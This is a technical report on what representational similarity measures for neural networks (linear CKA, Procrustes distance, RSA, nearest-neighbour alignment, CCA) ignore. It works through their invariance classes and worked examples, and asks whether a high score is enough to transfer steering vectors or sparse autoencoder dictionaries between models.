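# What representational similarity measures ignore, and what a fixed geometric template needs

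## What does it mean to say that two networks represent things in the same way?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, and the next layer computes with them. Researchers call a layer's activations the network's representation of the input at that layer, and those who study representational similarity ask how alike two representations are. The two may come from separately trained networks, from different layers of one network, or from one network at different points in its training. Neuroscientists compare brain areas and species in much the same way, and machine learning researchers took some of their measures from neuroscience.

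If a layer produces D numbers, each input becomes a point in a D-dimensional space, and a set of inputs becomes a cloud of points. Researchers store the cloud as an activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, works mainly with the rows. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) works with the columns, treating a neuron as the vector of its responses to all the inputs and a layer as the subspace that those vectors span. Different neurons, with different response strengths, can span the same subspace, so this approach leads to a looser idea of sameness.

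Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector called the residual stream for each token (a word or a piece of one). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream through one linear projection and adds its result back through another.

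Two tools for studying and changing these vectors recur in this report. Both come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes a long, mostly zero list of weights, f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where σ sets small values to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as W_dec f(x) + b_dec, and the columns of W_dec are the dictionary. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 65,000 directions for a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Explained variance, a common score for sparse autoencoders,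 is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. A reconstruction that scores zero is no better than always predicting the mean, and one with a negative score is worse.

A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour without changing its parameters. According to *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), a common way to compute one is to average the activations over each of two contrasting groups of examples and take the difference.

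Dictionaries and steering vectors are lists of numbers in one network's coordinates. Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, so reusing one network's dictionary in another that represents things in the same way would save a lot of work. Whether the dictionary would work there depends on what "the same way" means.

### Families of change

Suppose a network's layer has two coordinates and places three inputs at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). The distances between these points are 3, 4 and 5. A second network may place the same inputs at different points. Whether the two networks represent the inputs in the same way depends on which changes we ignore. The usual families of changes form a nested series, each containing the ones before it.

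| Family of changes | Effect on the activation matrix X | What survives | Distances in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | X stays as it is | Every number | 3, 4, 5 |
| Permutation | XP: the columns change order | Each coordinate's values, under a new label | 3, 4, 5 |
| Orthogonal transformation | XQ, with QᵀQ = I: the cloud rotates or reflects | All distances and angles | 3, 4, 5 |
| Rotation with scaling and shift | aXQ, plus the same vector added to every row | The cloud's shape, though not its size or position | 6, 8, 10 (for a = 2) |
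| Affine map | XA, plus the same vector added to every row, with A invertible | Straight lines and parallels, but in general no distances or angles | 6, 4, 7.2 (first coordinate doubled) |

Only the transformation in the last row distorts the geometry. Doubling only the first coordinate moves the second input from (3, 0) to (6, 0), so the nearest neighbour of the input at the origin is now the third input instead of the second. No information is lost, since halving the coordinate restores the original. But the two clouds are different for anyone who cares about which inputs lie close together.

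No family is right for every purpose. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright". Rotating such an embedding mixes the scales, so treating the rotated version as equivalent would ignore what each axis means.

### Sameness as an equivalence relation

Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, use ideas from the statistics of shapes to define precisely when two networks represent things in the same way. Let X and Y be activation matrices for the same inputs, with the same number of columns, and let G be a set of allowed transformations. X and Y are equivalent if X = YT for some T in G.

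For this relation to behave like sameness, G has to be a group. That means G contains the identity transformation I, the product of any two of its members, and the inverse of each member. Then X is equivalent to itself, because X = XI. If X = YT, then Y = XT⁻¹, so the order of the two networks doesn't matter. And if X = YT and Y = ZS, then X = ZST, so X is also equivalent to Z. These properties make the relation an equivalence relation, which divides all possible activation matrices into non-overlapping classes.

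The group condition ensures that sameness is transitive. If two networks counted as the same whenever their representations differed by a rotation of at most ten degrees, network A could match B, and B could match C, while A failed to match C, because two rotations of ten degrees can combine into one of twenty.

To allow for shifts and scalings, one subtracts each column's mean and divides the whole matrix by its overall size before looking for T. Affine maps require whitening, which rescales the cloud until it varies equally in all directions. The mismatch that remains after the best choice of T serves as a distance. Williams and colleagues prove that this distance is a true metric if every member of G preserves distances, which restricts G to the orthogonal transformations or a subgroup of them. Procrustes distance is the case where G consists of all rotations and reflections.

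A similarity measure's invariance class is the set of changes that leave its score the same. Even a perfect score shows at most that two networks are in the same class. It doesn't show where in the class each network is.

### Why a measure should ignore some changes and not others

Almost everyone agrees that a similarity measure should ignore some differences between networks, such as the order of neurons in a layer. That order is an accident of initialisation, but if two networks differ only in that order, subtracting one activation matrix from the other still gives a large mismatch. Researchers disagree about how many other differences a measure should ignore.

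Raghu and colleagues argued that two representations should count as the same if any invertible affine map turns one into the other. If a layer's activations X feed into a linear step with weights W, replacing X by XA and W by A⁻¹W leaves the output unchanged, so it seems natural to treat X and XA as the same representation. In a small demonstration, they trained two networks on the same toy task from different random starts. The most active neurons looked quite different in the two networks, but after a linear alignment the leading directions were almost identical up to sign.

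*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that a similarity measure ignores too much if it ignores all invertible linear maps. Part of the case is a theorem about layers with at least as many neurons as there are inputs. With 100 inputs and 100 or more neurons, for example, some invertible linear map turns any full-rank activation matrix into any other of the same size, so the measure has to give all these layers the same score. Some convolutional networks have layers wider than their whole training set, and the measure would be useless for those layers.

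They regard training as the deeper problem. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights, works fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Stretching one direction therefore changes what a network learns and when, but rotating the activations does not, because if the initial weights are drawn from a rotationally symmetric distribution, the rotated network has the same distribution of training paths. Scale also appears to carry information. Networks that start from different random weights develop similar large principal components (the directions of greatest variation), so the distances between inputs are also similar, and methods such as style transfer use those distances.

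So Kornblith and colleagues settle on a measure that ignores orthogonal transformations and isotropic scaling, which multiplies every coordinate by the same number. If the measure also ignored separate scaling of each coordinate, it would ignore every invertible linear map, because any invertible matrix breaks down into a rotation or reflection, a separate stretch along each axis, and another rotation or reflection. Ignoring rotation alone is easy. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) calls this a reasonable requirement and points to the table of dot products between inputs, which meets it because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ equals XXᵀ for any rotation Q.

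"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" also trained ten convolutional networks of identical design from different random starts and tested whether each layer's most similar layer in another network was the corresponding one. It was 99.3% of the time under linear CKA, the measure the paper proposed, but only 1.4% and 10.6% of the time under two versions of canonical correlation analysis, which ignores every invertible linear map. All the measures did reasonably well on transformers, so the result is weaker evidence for ignoring only a narrower family of maps than the convolutional figures suggest.

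Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, still defends the broader view that representations are defined only up to an invertible linear map, and concludes that distances and angles are artefacts of the chosen coordinates. Cain applied such a map to a hidden layer of a small network that classifies handwritten digits and corrected the final classifier to compensate. Every prediction stayed the same, but the lists of each input's ten nearest neighbours changed, with a mean overlap of 0.72 (neighbours on both lists divided by neighbours on either). Cain reports this as roughly 28% of neighbours changing. The share of each list that was replaced is closer to 16%, because every replacement also adds an extra neighbour to the combined list, which lowers the overlap further.

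Cain's construction works because a linear step comes straight after the layer, but the layers that read a transformer's residual stream normalise it first. The common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. A rotation doesn't change that size, and isotropic scaling cancels in the division. An uneven stretch changes the size by a different factor for each token, so no fixed correction to the next weights can undo it. The architecture of these models therefore singles out nearly the same family of transformations that Kornblith and colleagues reached by a different argument. As *ARO* (2026) also sets out, rotating all the matrices that read from or write to the stream together leaves the function unchanged.

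Which transformations are allowed, however, depends on the normalisation. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, notes that RMSNorm allows any rotation or reflection once its per-coordinate gains have been moved into the neighbouring weights, while LayerNorm, an older method that also subtracts the mean, allows only those that leave the direction of the mean in place. According to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026), keeping RMSNorm's gains where they are narrows the options much further, towards reordering coordinates and flipping their signs.

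Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a trained transformer that used a form of RMSNorm. They multiplied a random rotation into all its matrices, and its loss rose by far less than the variation between random seeds. But in a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer had extreme values. In an arbitrary coordinate system, large features should spread over many coordinates, so something in training must favour particular ones. Elhage and colleagues suspect Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. If they are right, the 2019 argument from training dynamics holds only approximately for models trained with Adam, even though the finished network works equally well in any rotated system.

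None of this settles which measure is correct, and perhaps nothing could. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) observes that the debate over these measures has always been about invariance, because there is no outside standard for a good similarity score. Researchers have to decide what a measure should ignore based on what they plan to use it for.

### From agreement to reuse

Reusing one network's geometry in another is more demanding than comparing the two. Suppose we make a copy B of network A by rotating its residual stream and correcting all the weights. If A's activation matrix is X, then B's is XQ, where Q is the rotation. The two networks behave identically, and any measure that ignores rotation gives them a perfect score. But if a steering vector v works in A, the direction that has the same effect in B is vQ. For a random rotation in 1,280 dimensions, the cosine between v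 and vQ is typically only about 0.03 in size, so the two are close to perpendicular. Adding v to B's activations will therefore almost certainly fail to have the intended effect, even though the similarity score is correct. Every direction in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has the same problem.

Anyone who knows Q can repair this in one line. Separately trained networks do not come with a Q, and whether one exists is an empirical question. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers of the same architecture do differ by a rotation, and that a single batch of activations is enough to learn it. A similarity score can show that two networks agree up to some family of changes. Is that enough to build one network on the other's geometry, or does one also need to know which change separates them?

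## What does each of the four measures treat as the same?

Whether agreement between two networks is enough for reuse depends partly on how much a perfect score determines about the relation between them. For linear CKA, RSA, Procrustes distance and mutual nearest-neighbour alignment, this follows from the formulas. With Euclidean distances, a perfect score on any of the four places no constraint on the rotation between the networks, and a perfect score on RSA or neighbour alignment leaves much more undetermined.

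Let X and Y be two networks' activation matrices for the same n inputs. Both are centred by subtracting each column's mean, which removes any shift. Let ‖X‖ be the overall size of X, defined as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

### Linear CKA

Linear CKA starts from K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, the two networks' tables of dot products between inputs. Each table has n rows and n columns, however wide the layer is. The score treats each table as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

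CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Kornblith and colleagues point out that the numerator equals ‖XᵀY‖², the sum of the squared dot products between every column of X and every column of Y. Comparing how two networks relate their inputs is therefore equivalent to comparing every neuron in one with every neuron in the other.

Replacing Y with a rotated and rescaled copy, aYQ, changes the table of dot products from L to a²L, because rotation leaves dot products unchanged. The factor a² cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. An uneven stretch A would change the table to YAAᵀYᵀ, and the AAᵀ does not cancel.

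The cosine is 1 only when one list is a positive multiple of the other, so a perfect score means K = cL for some positive number c. The matrices X and √c Y then have identical dot products between inputs. Dot products determine the length of every vector and the angle between any two, so X and √c Y can differ only by a rotation or reflection of the whole cloud: X = √c YQ. If one layer is narrower, adding columns of zeros to its matrix makes the widths equal without changing any dot product.

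Kornblith and colleagues also tested a version of CKA that replaces the dot product with a similarity that decays with distance. This version ignores scale only if the user sets the width of the decay relative to the typical distance between inputs, for example as a fraction of the median distance.

### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance does compare coordinates, but only after the best rotation or reflection:

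d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖, over all Q with QᵀQ = I

Finding the best Q takes no trial and error. The singular value decomposition YᵀX = USVᵀ splits YᵀX into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection), and the best choice is Q = UVᵀ. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the stretches, known as singular values, then

d(X, Y)² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …)

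Rotating Y beforehand does not change the Procrustes distance, because the minimum already covers every rotation. Whether scale and shift matter depends on how the data are prepared, which is why published descriptions seem to disagree. Klabunde and colleagues list the plain distance as sensitive to both, whereas *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) lists translation and isotropic scaling among the changes that the Procrustes shape distance ignores. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) reports that the plain distance depends on overall scale, but a version that measures the angle between the aligned matrices does not. Dividing each centred matrix by its size also removes the dependence on scale.

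After that division, the formula simplifies to d² = 2 − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …), and the distance is zero exactly when X/‖X‖ = (Y/‖Y‖)Q. Multiplying by ‖X‖ gives X = cYQ with c = ‖X‖/‖Y‖, which is the condition for a perfect linear CKA score. The scaled Procrustes distance is therefore zero exactly when linear CKA is perfect. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) uses the fact that the Procrustes distance between normalised representations equals the Bures distance, a standard metric on tables such as K and L. Both measures therefore depend on the activations only through their dot products.

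Procrustes similarity and linear CKA differ when the score is below perfect. Williams and colleagues attribute this to the numerators, since Procrustes sums the singular values of XᵀY and linear CKA sums their squares. Squaring gives the largest shared directions more weight, so a score of 0.9 does not mean the same degree of mismatch on both measures.

Procrustes is the only one of the four measures whose calculation produces an alignment map, Q. The score doesn't include Q, but anyone who wants to reuse a geometry can keep it. The data may still leave part of Q undetermined. After centring, n inputs vary in at most n − 1 directions, so with 500 inputs and a layer of 1,280 coordinates, at least 781 directions show no variation. Rotating the cloud within those directions doesn't change the distance, so even a distance of zero gives no information about how the two networks' coordinates correspond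 there.

The same formula gives a much stricter measure if Q may only reorder the columns. The distance is then zero only when the neurons of the two networks match one to one. *Soft Matching Distance* extends this kind of matching to layers with different numbers of neurons.

### RSA depends on two choices

To use RSA, a researcher picks a distance, computes it for every pair of inputs in each network, and correlates the two lists of n(n − 1)/2 numbers:

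RSA(X, Y) = corr( d(xᵢ, xⱼ), d(yᵢ, yⱼ) ), over all pairs i < j

The distance used determines which changes to a network leave its list unchanged, and the correlation used determines which changes to the list leave the score unchanged. Because users can choose both, "RSA" names a family of measures with different invariance classes.

Rotations, reflections and shifts leave Euclidean distances unchanged. Isotropic scaling multiplies them all by the same factor, which any ordinary correlation cancels. Pearson correlation also cancels a constant added to every distance, so a perfect Pearson score is weaker evidence of similarity than a perfect CKA score. For example, a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 and one with sides 4, 5 and 6 have a Pearson correlation of exactly 1 between their side lengths, although only the first has a right angle. Linear CKA between the two triangles is about 0.996.

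Spearman correlation uses only the ranks of the distances. It equals 1 whenever the two networks put all pairs of inputs in the same order from closest to furthest, with the same ties. Applying an increasing function, such as a square root or a logarithm, to either network's distances doesn't change the correlation.

Other distances have a larger effect on what RSA ignores. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the original form of RSA, from neuroscience, measured the similarity of two inputs by the Pearson correlation between their activation vectors, then compared the tables of similarities by Spearman correlation. This form does not ignore rotation. Pearson correlation first subtracts from each vector its own average across coordinates, which removes the component along (1, 1, …, 1). Most rotations move that direction, so what the subtraction removes depends on the coordinate system. This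 form ignores a shift only if it is the same in every coordinate, although Klabunde and colleagues list it as ignoring shifts. Adding a large number to a single coordinate of every input's activation vector pushes all the correlations towards 1.

Cosine distance ignores rotation and scale but not shift. It also ignores a separate positive rescaling of each input's vector, which no single linear map can produce. Mahalanobis distance, another option in the neuroscience literature, measures distance relative to how much the data vary in each direction. If the researcher estimates that variation from the same activations, stretching the activations changes the estimate to match, so RSA with this distance ignores every invertible affine map. An RSA score is therefore hard to interpret without the distance and correlation used to compute it.

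### Mutual nearest-neighbour alignment

For each input i, let Nˣ(i) be the set of its k nearest neighbours in the first network and Nʸ(i) the set in the second. The score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

m(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nˣ(i) ∩ Nʸ(i)| / k

Klabunde and colleagues describe a close variant that divides by the size of the two sets' union instead of by k. If the two networks share a fraction m of an input's k neighbours, the variant gives m/(2 − m) for that input. Both versions therefore reach 1 exactly when every input has the same k neighbours in both networks. Neither version takes account of the neighbours' order or distances within the set.

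With Euclidean distance, rotating, reflecting, shifting or isotropically scaling a representation preserves the order of distances from any input, so each input keeps the same neighbours. With cosine similarity, the usual choice in the work that Klabunde and colleagues survey, a shift can change the neighbours.

But the invariance class includes much more than these maps. Suppose a network places its inputs in two distant clusters, each with more than k members. Moving one cluster ten times further away leaves every neighbourhood intact, and so does rotating one cluster in place. In general, no single linear or affine map can rotate one cluster while keeping the other still. Which changes preserve neighbourhoods depends on the data and strongly on k. One extra input halfway between the clusters could make the same rotation alter a neighbourhood. If k = n − 1, every input has all the others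 as neighbours, and any two networks score 1.

### How far do ranks fix a shape?

With enough inputs, the ranks of the distances between representations can determine almost all of their geometry. Kleindessner and Luxburg (2014), in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding*, proved a conjecture from the 1960s that knowing which of any two pairs of points is closer together approximately determines a large finite set of points up to a similarity transformation. Such a transformation combines a rotation or reflection with a shift and isotropic scaling. A perfect Spearman RSA score with Euclidean distances guarantees that two representations agree on all these comparisons. Under the theorem's conditions, it therefore comes close to implying a perfect CKA score.

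Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, needed less information, only comparisons of the form "i is closer to j than to k". Each input's full ranking of all the others contains these. The theorem concerns points that come to fill a bounded, connected, open region of d-dimensional space, and a map that carries them into another d-dimensional space without reversing any comparison. For two or more dimensions, the proof runs roughly as follows:

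1. The map cannot make sudden jumps, so it extends to a continuous function on the whole region.
2. Points at equal distances from x stay at equal distances from x. Pushing one of them slightly outwards gives an inequality that the map preserves, and continuity turns the inequality into an equality as the push shrinks to nothing.
3. Equilateral triangles therefore stay equilateral, as do their higher-dimensional counterparts. Two such figures that share a face are mirror images of each other, and it follows that the map sends the midpoint between their tips to the midpoint between the images of the tips.
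4. A continuous map that preserves midpoints is affine.
5. An affine map that keeps equal distances equal cannot stretch one direction more than another, so it is a similarity transformation.

Comparisons among a finite set of points leave some slack in their positions. Coda and Arias-Castro (2026) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* that the arrangements satisfying a finite list of strict comparisons form an open set, so every point can move a little. The amount of slack depends on the largest gap between the points. Arias-Castro bounds the error by a constant times the gap when all comparisons between pairs are available, and by a constant times its square root for the weaker three-point comparisons, under some extra conditions on the region. *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* (2019) gives an explicit bound for points on a line between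 0 and 1, endpoints included. If every spot on the line is within α of a point, three-point comparisons fix every position to within 2α(log₂(1/α) + 3/2). This bound is about 0.16 for α = 0.01 and 0.02 for α = 0.001.

The gap can shrink very slowly for neural networks because their activations can have many dimensions. In d dimensions, it shrinks no faster than n^(−1/d), so halving it takes about 2ᵈ times as many inputs. That is four times as many in two dimensions and about a thousand times as many in ten. For a layer whose activations fill all 1,280 of its dimensions, the factor has 386 digits. Arias-Castro treats d as fixed and implicitly assumes it is small.

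Activations may occupy far fewer dimensions than the layer has coordinates, but this breaks another condition of the theorem, that both sets of points lie in the same d-dimensional space. A second network's points can bend into the spare dimensions. Suppose 100 inputs lie at equal steps along a straight line in one network, while in another each step has the same length but is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Inputs i and j are |i − j| steps apart on the line and √|i − j| apart in the second network, so the order of all the distances is the same. Rank-based RSA is therefore exactly 1 despite the different shapes, and the neighbours agree for every k if ties are broken the same way in both networks. Linear CKA is about 0.95.

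Coda and Arias-Castro extend the theory to points on a sphere, compared by cosine similarity. This case is relevant because RMSNorm, apart from its per-coordinate gains, puts all activation vectors on a sphere. In three or more dimensions, three-point comparisons determine the points up to a rotation or reflection if the points become dense in some open patch of the sphere. On a circle, density in a patch is not enough. If all the points lie on one half of the circle, halving every angle squeezes them into a quarter of it, which preserves every comparison but is not a rotation or reflection.

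Neighbour graphs carry even less information, because they record only which points are among the k nearest. *Local Ordinal Embedding* (Terada and Luxburg, 2014) argues that this local information is enough in the large-sample limit. Arias-Castro reports that the result requires k to grow faster than n^(2/(2+d)) (log n)^(d/(2+d)), but notes that the argument relies on an earlier proof that appears incomplete. He offers a substitute with stronger assumptions, namely that all comparisons among each point's k nearest neighbours are available and that k grows faster than √(n log n). For 10,000 inputs, √(n log n) is about 300, so a score based on ten neighbours is far below the range this theorem covers. The region also has to be connected, because local information cannot fix the position of one distant cluster relative to another, as in the two-cluster example above.

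The ordinal theorems show that ranks can determine the whole shape under certain conditions, but activations in the wide layers of trained networks are unlikely to meet those conditions. A perfect linear CKA score, by contrast, determines the shape of the inputs in the sample whatever their number or dimension.

### The measures that do ignore affine maps

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores affine maps, and linear regression ignores them on one side only. Linear CKA, Procrustes distance, neighbour alignment and RSA with Euclidean distance do not ignore them, so the common claim that representational similarity measures in general ignore affine maps is wrong.

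CCA finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the ones before. A common score is the average of all the correlations. Williams and colleagues show that this is equivalent to whitening both matrices and then solving the Procrustes problem. Whitening replaces X with X(XᵀX)^(−1/2). If X changes to XA, with A invertible, its columns still span the same subspace, so the whitened matrix changes only by a rotation, which Procrustes ignores. For two full-rank layers of equal width, the score is 1 exactly when Y = XA for some invertible A. Williams and colleagues also define a partial whitening, with a parameter that varies continuously from CCA to Procrustes.

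SVCCA is only partly invariant to affine transformations, although Raghu and colleagues argued for affine invariance when they introduced it. It discards the smallest principal components before applying CCA, and an uneven stretch can change which components are smallest.

Linear regression predicts one network's activations from the other's and reports the share of variation that the fit captures:

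R² = 1 − min ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖², over all matrices B

If the predictor Y becomes YA, the fit uses A⁻¹B in place of B, and R² stays the same. If the target X becomes XA, errors in the stretched directions count for more, and R² generally changes. R² is 1 whenever X = YB, even if B is not invertible. For example, when Y has two independent columns and X contains only one of them, Y predicts X perfectly, but X does not fully predict Y.

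Kornblith and colleagues compare CCA and linear CKA by writing both in terms of principal components. Each measure adds up the squared overlaps between every component of X and every component of Y. CCA counts all the overlaps equally, while linear CKA weights each one by the variances of the two components. A stretch changes these variances, so it changes linear CKA but not CCA.

A measure that ignores the variances cannot distinguish between full-rank layers that have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs. This follows from a theorem by Kornblith and colleagues, which can be proved as follows. Suppose that X and Y each have n rows, p ≥ n columns and full rank. We can add p − n rows to each to make square, invertible matrices X′ and Y′. Then A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and X′A = Y′, so XA = Y.

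After centring, CCA can't distinguish full-rank layers once the number of coordinates reaches one less than the number of inputs. For example, an affine map can turn any triangle into any other, so with three inputs and two coordinates, CCA gives a perfect score to a right-angled triangle and a needle-thin one. The same happens with 1,000 inputs and 1,280 coordinates if the activations have full rank. Regression from a layer this wide can also fit any target perfectly, even if the layer contains only random noise. Linear CKA can still tell such layers apart, although Klabunde and colleagues point to work that recommends a bias-corrected estimate when there are fewer inputs than coordinates.

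### A rectangle, rotated and stretched

Four inputs placed at the corners of a rectangle, (±1, ±2), are enough to show these differences. Each corner is 2 away from its horizontal neighbour, 4 from its vertical neighbour and about 4.47 from the opposite corner.

If a second network rotates the rectangle by 90 degrees, no distances change, so CKA, both versions of RSA and neighbour overlap are all 1, and Procrustes distance is 0. But the corner at (1, 2) moves to (−2, 1), and the dot product of those two vectors is 0. The same is true at every corner, so the mean cosine between matching vectors is 0. If the first network's activations were used, unrotated, to predict the second's, the squared error would be 10 per corner against a variation of 5, giving an explained variance of −1.

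Stretching the original rectangle horizontally by a factor of 1.5 instead makes the distances 3, 4 and 5. Their order is unchanged, so rank-based RSA stays at 1, and each corner's nearest neighbour is still the horizontal one. The summed squares along the two axes change from 4 and 16 to 9 and 16. Because the axes have not turned, linear CKA is the cosine between (4, 16) and (9, 16), about 0.96. The Procrustes similarity uses the square roots of these sums, so it is the cosine between (2, 4) and (3, 4), which is 0.98 and corresponds to a scaled distance of 0.18.

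Stretching the rectangle horizontally by a factor of 2.5 makes it 5 wide and 4 tall, so every corner has a new nearest neighbour and the overlap is 0. The overlap drops abruptly as the stretch passes a factor of 2, whereas CKA declines smoothly to 0.73. With two neighbours instead of one, the overlap would still be 1, since the opposite corner is always the furthest away. CCA stays at 1 throughout because each stretch is an invertible linear map.

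The rectangle also shows that the original, correlation-based form of RSA depends on the coordinate system. With only two coordinates, the correlation between two activation vectors is always 1 or −1. In the original position, the two upper corners correlate perfectly with each other, as do the two lower ones. After a clockwise turn of 45 degrees, the two corners that were on the right correlate perfectly instead, as do the two that were on the left. The RSA score between the original and rotated rectangles is therefore −0.5. This is an extreme case, since a wide layer has many directions besides (1, 1, …, 1), but the coordinate system matters there too.

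In the table, X and Y are centred, Q is a rotation or reflection, c and a are positive numbers, and RSA and neighbour overlap use Euclidean distance. For contrast, the table includes the mean cosine, which compares coordinates without aligning them.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | Perfect exactly when | Rotated 90° | Stretched 1.5 times | Stretched 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, isotropic scaling, shift | X = cYQ | 1 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
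| Scaled Procrustes distance (0 is perfect) | Rotation, reflection, isotropic scaling, shift | X = cYQ | 0 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| RSA with Pearson correlation | Any change that multiplies all distances by one positive number and adds one constant | Each distance in X is a times the distance in Y, plus a constant | 1 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| RSA with Spearman correlation | Any change that keeps the order of all distances | All distances have the same order, including ties | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
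| Mutual nearest-neighbour alignment (k = 1) | Any change that keeps each input's nearest neighbour | Every input has the same nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CCA (full rank, equal widths) | Every invertible affine map | X = YA, with A invertible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean cosine between matching vectors | Only a positive rescaling of each vector | Matching vectors point the same way | 0 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

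## How much can differ when a score is high but not perfect?

Separately trained networks never match perfectly, so researchers have to decide what a score of 0.95 or 0.99 rules out. A measure ignores some differences by design, such as rotation, but others barely change the score. Deleting a feature, for example, may lower linear CKA only to 0.99995, which most people would read as a perfect match. Such differences fall outside the measure's invariance class, but they can be just as serious for anyone who wants to reuse a geometry.

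### Why small features barely affect linear CKA

Suppose a layer encodes two uncorrelated features along perpendicular directions, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other with a standard deviation of 1. Their variances are 100 and 1. If we delete the second feature and compare the damaged layer with the original, linear CKA is

100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) ≈ 0.99995

The Procrustes similarity, which is the sum of the singular values after scaling both matrices to the same size, is 10/√101, or about 0.995. Yet the damaged layer no longer contains the second feature, so no readout can recover it from that layer.

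The same calculation works for any number of features. If λ stands for the variance along each principal component, deleting some of the components gives

CKA = √(Σ λ² over the kept components / Σ λ² over all components)

Procrustes similarity = √(Σ λ over the kept components / Σ λ over all components)

The Procrustes similarity is the square root of the share of variance that remains, whereas linear CKA squares each variance before adding them. A feature with a tenth of the main feature's standard deviation has a hundredth of its variance and a ten-thousandth of its weight in linear CKA.

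| Features in the layer | Deleted | Variance kept | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One with standard deviation 10, one with standard deviation 1 | The smaller one | 99.0% | 0.99995 | 0.995 |
| One with standard deviation 10, a hundred with standard deviation 1 | All hundred small ones | 50% | 0.995 | 0.707 |
| One with standard deviation 10, one that is zero except on one input in 1,000, where it is 10 | The rare one | 99.9% | 0.9999995 | 0.9995 |

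In the second row, 100 of the 101 features are missing and linear CKA is still 0.995. Something similar could happen in a residual stream where a few coordinates take extreme values, if those values vary a lot between inputs. When the rare feature in the third row appears, it is as large as a typical swing of the main feature, but it appears so rarely that its variance is only 0.1. A random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of not containing it, and every measure then gives a perfect score.

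RSA with Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation also stays above 0.99 in the first row if the features are normally distributed. Nearest-neighbour alignment detects the difference in that row much better. With 1,000 inputs, fewer than half of each input's ten nearest neighbours stay the same. Close neighbours differ little in the main feature, so the small feature affects which ones are closest. This advantage shrinks in a wide layer, where hundreds of other directions contribute to every distance.

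*Geometric Stability* (2026) reports the same imbalance in synthetic data. Removing only the leading principal component cut linear CKA from 1.0 to 0.27. By the formula above, that component accounted for about 93% of the sum of squared variances. Adding small amounts of noise outside the directions that held 90% of the variance left linear CKA above 0.999.

### High scores between networks that differ

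Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, applied this kind of deletion to BERT, an early transformer language model with 768 coordinates per layer. They removed principal components from the last layer, smallest first, and tested how well a linear classifier (a probe) could still tell positive sentences from negative ones. They counted a deletion as detectable if it changed the similarity score more than retraining BERT from a different random seed did.

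Linear CKA reached that threshold only after 97% of the components were removed, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance reached it at about 85% of the components, with accuracy at 70%, and a weighted form of CCA at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%. The drawback of this sensitivity is that weighted CCA also placed layer 7 of one BERT further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in the first BERT.

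Optimising a similarity score also favours large components. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, 2024) adjusted synthetic datasets to maximise their similarity scores with a target dataset. The synthetic data matched the target's largest principal component first, and matched smaller components much earlier with a Procrustes score than with CKA. High scores did not guarantee that the synthetic data contained the information needed for the task, and CKA was among the worst measures in this respect.

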